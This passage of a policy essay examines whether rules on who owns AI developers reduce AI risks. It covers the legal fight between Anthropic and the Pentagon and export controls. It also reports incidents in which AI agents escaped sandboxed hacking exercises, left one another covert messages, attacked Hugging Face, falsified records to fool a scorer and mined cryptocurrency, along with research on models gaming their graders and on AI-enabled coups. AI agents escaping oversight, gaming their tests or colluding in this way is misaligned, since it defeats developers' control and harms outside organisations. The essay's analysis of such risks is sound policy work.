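A government could hold a similar share in a frontier developer, with a veto over releasing a model, selling the company or moving model weights abroad. Like the OpenAI Foundation committee's power to halt a release, this veto could stop a dangerous model. It would not let an official order engineers to build a hidden loyalty into a model, but an official could demand something in return for approval. For example, the government might refuse to approve a harmless merger until the developer changed how its chatbot describes the government, and the public might learn only that the merger went through.

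### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top secret work after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select and attack a target by itself.

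In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on military use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal decisions and AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet make lethal decisions reliably, and that lawmakers had not considered AI surveillance when they wrote existing law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

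Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If fully enforced, Hegseth's order could have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on, because Amazon and Google, which supply them, also sell cloud services to the military. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban those commercial dealings.

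On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Congress wrote both to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems, and neither depends on who owns the supplier. Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon acted because of its terms of use, not its shareholders.

The Pentagon based its case mainly on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. He also complained in the memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*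 (2026) identifies that operation, from media reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

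In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it covers covert acts, not a company's public position on contract terms. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any AI supplier could try to poison a model.

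Lin also found that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Lin thought neither was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

Her reliance on the Pentagon's tests is the weakest part of this reasoning, since auditors often fail to find a loyalty even when they know what kind to look for. But that weakness applies to every closed model the Pentagon might buy, so although it is a reason to distrust AI suppliers in general, it doesn't justify singling out the one that stated its limits openly.

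A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a broader definition in a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Anthropic had argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors, and that it had no ties to foreign adversaries. The majority answered that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and some had already stopped government users from completing tasks. The majority said it did not matter that Anthropic can't reach an installed model, because the Pentagon will need newer ones. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because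 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, and did not think a supplier that openly enforces its contract was committing such acts. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and becoming a security threat.

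The majority's reading drops two of the three conditions that make an owner's identity informative. Anthropic can influence what Claude does, but the majority required neither a hostile motive nor concealment, and the company had published its restrictions. On this reading, the law could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests, which includes all the large American ones. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough, though the court deferred heavily to his judgment on both. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling will make commercial companies wary of defence work.

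Defenders of the Pentagon base their case on the needs of soldiers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. The military does need to know that a tool will work, but it could have got that assurance by buying a different one, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The designation also gave the Pentagon control over contractors, who may no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, while the appeals court accepted that the Secretary wanted a clean break rather than an inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

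Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, so Claude remains excluded from Pentagon systems under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). After Lin's decision, Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

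### Export controls on American models

The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models' ability to find serious software flaws without help reportedly prompted the directive. Anthropic had said that a preview version found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

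Within four months, one department had called Anthropic's products too risky to buy, and another had called them too valuable to export. These positions can be consistent, since a weapon can be unreliable for its owner and still dangerous in an enemy's hands. But they show how much power a government has over a developer it owns no part of. The government decided who could buy Claude at home and abroad, and it threatened to take Claude on its own terms.

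Such orders can also protect the public. A licence requirement may keep a capable hacking tool from criminals, and only a government can impose one on every developer. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. Such orders are easier to defend when a statute defines them, they apply to all developers equally, and a court can review them before they take effect. The February announcements met none of these conditions.

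### Should a government own part of a lab?

The simplest argument for public shareholding is that the public would share in the gains. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.4 trillion. If a fund owned half and paid out 2 per cent of its value a year, it would distribute about $14 billion, or a little over $100 for each American household. A tax on profits could raise similar sums, but it would not capture the rise in share value that comes before a company makes any profit.

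Supporters can also argue that government shares would make developers more accountable, because elected officials, whom voters can remove, would have some say over companies that now answer to a handful of founders. That accountability depends on the votes attached to the shares and on who casts them. At U.S. Steel, the president alone holds the veto, and most voters will never choose a president because of a steel plant.

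The case for holding shares to get information is weaker. An ordinary shareholder learns roughly what every other shareholder learns. An observer seat on the board or a legal duty to report would reveal much more, and the legal duty would cover every developer without giving the government a financial interest in any of them.

The main objection to government shareholding is the financial interest it creates. Suppose the government owned a 10 per cent stake in Anthropic, worth about $140 billion, and a safety regulator wanted to delay a model. If the delay cut the share price by 5 per cent, the stake would lose about $7 billion in value. Officials who answer to the same president as the fund holding the shares would know how much money a strict decision would lose the government.

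A government that owned part of an AI developer would also regulate that company's rivals. In February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, while OpenAI's chief executive was discussing a donation of shares with the White House. The overlap does not show that one influenced the other, but if the government had already owned part of OpenAI, few people would have believed that its decision against Anthropic was impartial. The Commerce Department both negotiates for shares in companies and decides export licences, so the conflict could arise within a single department.

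Some fund designs would reduce the conflict between owning AI developers and regulating them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies and invests at arm's length from the ministries that regulate business. An American fund could hold equal, non-voting stakes in every large developer, under managers whom the president cannot dismiss. The government would then have no reason as a shareholder to favour one lab, but it would still have a reason to want the whole industry to grow quickly. Without votes, it would also lose the influence over companies that the accountability argument for public ownership depends on.

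Government control also concentrates power that is now divided. A private developer can refuse an official's request, as Anthropic did, and an official can restrain a developer. If the same people ran both the government and the developer, neither check would remain. That loss would matter most if a few people tried to use AI to seize power. A passive 1 per cent stake hardly weakens these checks, but a controlling stake or a broad veto would weaken them substantially. So would a practice of punishing companies that refuse requests, even if the government owned no shares.

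### Who can trust a model that a state controls

A feature that reassures one government may alarm another. The Pentagon wanted a Claude that would not refuse a lawful order. A German ministry would have reason to worry about such a model, because "lawful" means lawful under American law, which protects foreigners abroad much less than Americans. Even the terms Anthropic defended prohibited mass surveillance only of Americans and allowed intelligence work against foreigners. Similarly, a party official on a subsidiary's board may reassure Beijing and put off a customer in Taipei.

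Citizens may not share their own government's view either, and no owner would have everyone's trust. An American who fears domestic surveillance might prefer a developer that can say no to the Pentagon, while one who fears a private company's influence over the army might prefer a developer that cannot.

The US government would fail several of the tests it applies to China. Treasury's definition of control covers the power to decide whether a company closes its plants, so the US government's veto at U.S. Steel would count as control if a foreign state held it. Intel would probably pass because the government's stake is passive. Sanders's plan would give the government 50 per cent of each big developer, enough to meet the threshold the Commerce Department uses for listed companies' affiliates. Any other country would find it hard to draft its own version of the Pentagon's ban on AI subject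 to foreign influence or control without covering Anthropic, because the US government decided in June which foreigners could use Anthropic's models.

The best defence of the American position is that its companies can challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued within a week of its designation, and a judge blocked most of the government's measures before the end of March. The government had to file its reasons publicly, and reporters covered every stage. Chinese law provides no comparable way to suspend an order from the security services. This difference makes a secret order to alter a model harder to impose in the United States. Companies can still lose, however. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the conduct of a war.

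Foreign customers get much less from these protections. After the June withdrawal, customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy and no part in the licensing decision. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and run models on computers they control. Few could build replacement models, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

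## Which alignment risks ownership rules reach

An ownership rule can reduce a risk only if the risk depends on who owns or controls the developer. Misalignment depends least on who the owner is. In 2026 it contributed to a series of incidents at four developers whose owners have little in common.

### Four owners, one kind of failure

Developers measure how well a model can hack through exercises on computers that should have no internet connection. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had left such an exercise and entered real organisations' systems.

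| Developer | Who controls it | What its models entered | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Hugging Face's servers and part of OpenAI's own research network | Agents found ways out of their isolated computers |
| Anthropic | Seven founders and a trust | Outside systems, in four incidents | An outside partner's exercise had a faulty set-up |
| Google | Two founders | Three organisations' systems | A contractor's exercise had the same fault |
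| Meta | One founder | An outside system | A contractor left the connection open by mistake |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the largest incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

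Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the answers by a shortcut but believed that an automatic scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as undirected by any human.

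METR's evidence is strong on what the agents did but weaker on why they did it. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine. It could also remove confidential material, though METR reported no important removals beyond those it marked. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. To read the records, it relied on AI agents that were often unreliable.

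Anthropic assessed its own incidents in September. In each one, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

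In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now thinks it relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it did.

Google's case came from a test in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Gemini guessed passwords or found login details online, and Google said the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. The contractor Irregular ran that test and also the one in which Meta's model exploited a security flaw, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

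The Straits Times links Irregular to incidents at all four companies, so these are not four independent pieces of evidence. Irregular's mistake probably explains why several models had an internet connection, but not what the models did next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way out of OpenAI's systems. The number of incidents at each company also does not show which owner is safest. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while gathering records for METR, because its first search had missed those records.

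Other evidence does not depend on the contractor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier assessment of the most capable internal models at the same four companies. METR concluded that agents working there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

A Chinese developer had a similar failure before any of them disclosed one. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by engineers working with Alibaba's systems, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. The engineers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the traffic matched episodes in which ROME, the agent they were training, ran code nobody had asked for. ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency.

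### A cause that lies in training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader, usually automated, approves of its output. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or to work out what the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in either case whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or those of its company's leadership. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. They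 then gave both copies a task where they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

Late in training, the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points within one company, under the same owners. The later model also favoured what the grader rewarded over what it took to be the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. If a model can favour the grader over the company's chief executive, shareholders, who are further removed, have little chance of preventing this just by wanting something better.

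Højmark and colleagues studied versions without safety training, so their figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. But they cite signs of the same behavior at other developers, including early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check. They expect the behavior to become more common as developers use more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader rewards works in almost any task.

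OpenAI's investigation of the July attack found that, during one training run behind the model that led the attack, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common, and training reinforced them. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of contacting one another grew out of training in which it let some of them cooperate. Anthropic's findings are less clear. It identified no single root cause. Biased reasoning did not become more frequent during training, although adding more alignment exercises reduced it.

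No existing ownership rule would have prevented these incidents. CFIUS had no foreign purchase to review, and limits on American investment abroad do not apply to American developers. New York's ownership statement would have named some of the owners without changing the tests. The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release would not have stopped the attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. Its safety committee could have demanded better procedures for internal tests, but only if it had known they were needed. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant.

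### Hidden loyalties and seizures of power

Who controls a developer matters much more for hidden loyalties, because a hidden loyalty always serves someone. Audits often miss one unless the auditors know whom it serves, so it is more valuable to keep a hostile owner away from the training systems in the first place. CFIUS can block such an owner's access when the owner is a foreign buyer.

Nobody has shown that a released frontier model has a hidden loyalty. The nearest known case is the instruction about South Africa that somebody added to Grok's prompt in 2025. Grok's owner was an American, so screening for foreign owners could not have prevented it. A ban on foreign owners also would not stop an employee or an outsider from poisoning the training data.

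Seizure of power is the risk for which domestic owners matter at least as much as foreign ones. In a 2025 report that accompanies the online summary *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe several ways AI could replace the people whose help a coup has always needed. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone at a lab might build a secret loyalty into models, which could pass it on when they help train their successors. Or a few people might keep the strongest models for hacking or military planning to themselves.

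"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" compares such coups with AI takeover. In a takeover, a very capable, misaligned system seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup, a small group seizes power using a system it controls. The paper rates the two risks as comparable in importance and coups as far more neglected.

The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace the people a plotter would otherwise need, and on governments and companies letting it do so. Today, a plot inside one lab would face rival labs with similar models and engineers who might expose it. Those obstacles would weaken if one developer moved far ahead of the others or needed few engineers.

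The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence on whether AI agents would refuse, as human helpers might. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent soon took part. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help their peers. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from taking private data. One agent that had hesitated went ahead after another posted "GO".

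This sample exaggerates how willing the models are. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the tests, but only about 1,200 used the board, and many of those were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. But the people who control a lab can run a model without those protections, as OpenAI did in its tests, and a plotter would have good reason to do so.

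The people best placed to use AI to seize power in a country, such as a president, a general or the head of a lab, already have power there. In early 2025 Elon Musk led the Trump administration's campaign to cut federal agencies while controlling xAI. There is no evidence that he used Grok to seize power, but no ownership rule prevented him from holding both positions.

A legislature could apply ownership rules to domestic controllers by capping the votes any one person holds in a frontier developer, or by reviewing domestic buyers as Britain does. This would address the danger more directly than screening foreigners, but it would give ministers or a president more influence over who runs the labs, and these officials are among the people who might misuse the labs. Dividing control between founders and independent trustees avoids that problem, but only if the trustees would be willing to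 dismiss a chief executive.

### Misuse and stolen weights

In most known cases of misuse, the attacker had no stake in the developer. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to compromise thousands of login details in under six hours. The owner of the chatbot's developer gained nothing. Safeguards and account checks can hinder such an attacker, but they can't hinder one who runs a downloaded model.

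Owners affect misuse when they weaken safeguards. The lawsuits over Grok's sexual images allege that management ignored warnings, and the owner in charge was again domestic. Ownership tests can also apply to customers. Anthropic refuses service to companies owned by Chinese firms, which may reduce copying and military use but would not stop an independent criminal using a stolen card.

Ownership sometimes affects the risk that a model's weights are stolen. An investor with access to a developer's systems could copy a model, and CFIUS can remove that access before a deal closes. The known leaks happened in other ways. In 2023 people shared Meta's first Llama model online after the company had given it to selected researchers. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. In January 2026 a federal jury in California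 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he was building a business in China. Ding took designs rather than weights, and he got them through his job, without any involvement by Google's shareholders.

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. According to eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*, Google has reported more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract Gemini's reasoning and linked the activity to North Korea, Russia and China, among other countries. A rule about Google's owners would not affect these users. In future, a model might also steal weights from its own developer. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters in July, and the company has since tightened control of its weights.

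### Each risk against each instrument

| Risk | Screening foreign investors | Limits on investing abroad | Bans by developer's country | Trusts and foundations at labs | Rules on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | No effect | Might slow some foreign developers | Keeps some buyers away from some models | Can fund safety work or delay a release | Direct, but limited by weak tests |
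| Hidden loyalty | Strong against a foreign buyer | No effect | Protects the buyers covered, if the loyalty serves that state | Can stop a chief executive, if trustees find out | Could be strong; current laws do not name it |
| Seizure of power by controllers | Foreign buyers only | No effect | Little effect | The main existing check | Could help; current laws leave it out |
| Misuse | Little effect | No effect | Attackers can ignore it | Can protect the safeguards budget | Strong for hosted models, weak for open ones |
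| Stolen weights | Strong when an investor would gain access | No effect | No effect | Can protect the security budget | Direct, through security duties |

Limits on investing abroad reduce these risks least, since there is little evidence that they slow Chinese developers. Screening foreign buyers does much more, but mainly when the buyer would gain access or control. Bans on models from particular countries protect a ministry better than the public, since an attacker can choose any model.

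### Whether owners matter indirectly

The best argument for wider ownership rules is that owners affect every risk in the table through money and time. They choose the people who set the safety budget and decide whether to stop training. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the July attack. The company moved staff to safety and security work and acknowledged significant costs and delays. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A controlling shareholder who objected to those costs could have replaced the managers who accepted them.

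If ownership strongly affected such choices, labs with protective structures should keep their promises better than others. The record so far gives little support for that:

- OpenAI, under its nonprofit, revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
- Anthropic, with its trust already in place, gave up a central promise in February 2026. It had pledged not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.
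- Google, which two founders control, removed a pledge in February 2025 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.
- xAI, under a single owner, missed its own deadline in May 2025 for publishing a final safety framework.

These changes differ in seriousness, and nobody knows what each company would have done under other owners. Anthropic's trust may have prevented a larger retreat. But OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their changes partly by what competitors might do, and a trust or foundation does not remove competitors. Ownership therefore seems to affect the pressure managers feel from investors much more than the pressure they feel from rival labs.

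A second version of the argument concerns enforcement. California can demand records from OpenAI, fine it and take it to court. It has no practical way to do this to a developer in Hangzhou, whatever its statutes require. Someone who believes misalignment is the main danger could therefore support restrictions on Chinese models to make up for the regulator's inability to inspect their developers, without assuming that the owners have bad intentions.

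This is a serious argument, but it supports a rule about where a developer works and whether it accepts inspection. A Chinese-owned lab in San Francisco has staff, computers and bank accounts within California's jurisdiction, while an American-owned lab that trains its models in the Gulf may keep important records outside it. Ownership also matters when a foreign parent could order its subsidiary to withhold those records, or when the parent's government forbids disclosure. A regulator could partly address this problem by requiring the subsidiary to keep its training logs locally, under the control of someone the parent cannot dismiss.

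A government could make foreign developers' access to its market depend on inspection instead of nationality. A company that refused inspection would lose access whether it was French or Chinese. Chinese developers might often fail to meet this requirement because of China's secrecy rules, but unlike a flat ban, the requirement would give them a reason to improve. As with a ban, people could still download the weights of a developer that refused.

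Inspection also has to reach far enough into a company to be useful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its team had six days at OpenAI and no mandate to investigate training. A state with jurisdiction could require the longer investigation, and the developer's owners would have no say in its scope.

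### Rules about conduct

The main alternative to an ownership rule is a duty that applies to every frontier developer, whoever owns it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and how it protects unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who raise concerns. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all headquartered in California and far exceed the law's revenue threshold.

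New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws address misalignment, misuse and theft more directly than any ownership rule, but the 2026 incidents expose gaps in both.

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found at least 96 agent records with entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents probably fall outside the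 definition, because Claude concealed nothing.

SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework. A company can weaken its framework without permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The first three changes listed above could have happened under this law, as long as the company publicly explained any change to its framework. The benefit is that employees, customers and legislators would know about the change. xAI's delay is different, because the law now requires a large developer to publish a framework.

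A stricter rule could require specific precautions. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A duty to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would have been a small burden compared with the damage, and it would apply equally to founder-controlled and state-owned labs.

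Such duties tend to work better against failures that have already happened than against new ones. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as being in a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the exercise, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

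The details of a rule also matter. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses a scheme in which agents operate under checkable promises, such as a list of the computers they may contact. Checking that promise could have exposed ROME's outside connection, but only if the agent had used a tool that recorded the destination. It would not have caught OpenAI's agents leaving messages, because they used a software repository they had permission to contact. Checking a promise to read from the repository but not write to it would have exposed the messages. An inspector who checked only that the company had a list of approved destinations would have found the list but missed this gap.

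Conduct rules could also cover hidden loyalties and seizures of power, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act list neither. A law could require two people to approve every change to training data, with a record that neither can erase, and let outside auditors read the data. CFIUS could impose similar terms on a foreign buyer, while a general law would also bind a domestic founder. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that labs also avoid keeping versions of their models that will carry out any instruction. Labs could instead make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

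Outside auditors are the newest part of this approach. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September. It covers SpaceX, and therefore Grok, without changing Musk's voting power.

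The companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due at the end of January 2027. An auditor whom the developer selects, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. American accountants faced the same conflict, and in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. METR avoided the payment problem at OpenAI, but it depended on the company for access and acknowledged that concern about discouraging future cooperation had affected its editing.

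No Chinese developer is among the six. Alibaba's engineers voluntarily disclosed ROME's actions in a paper about how they trained it.
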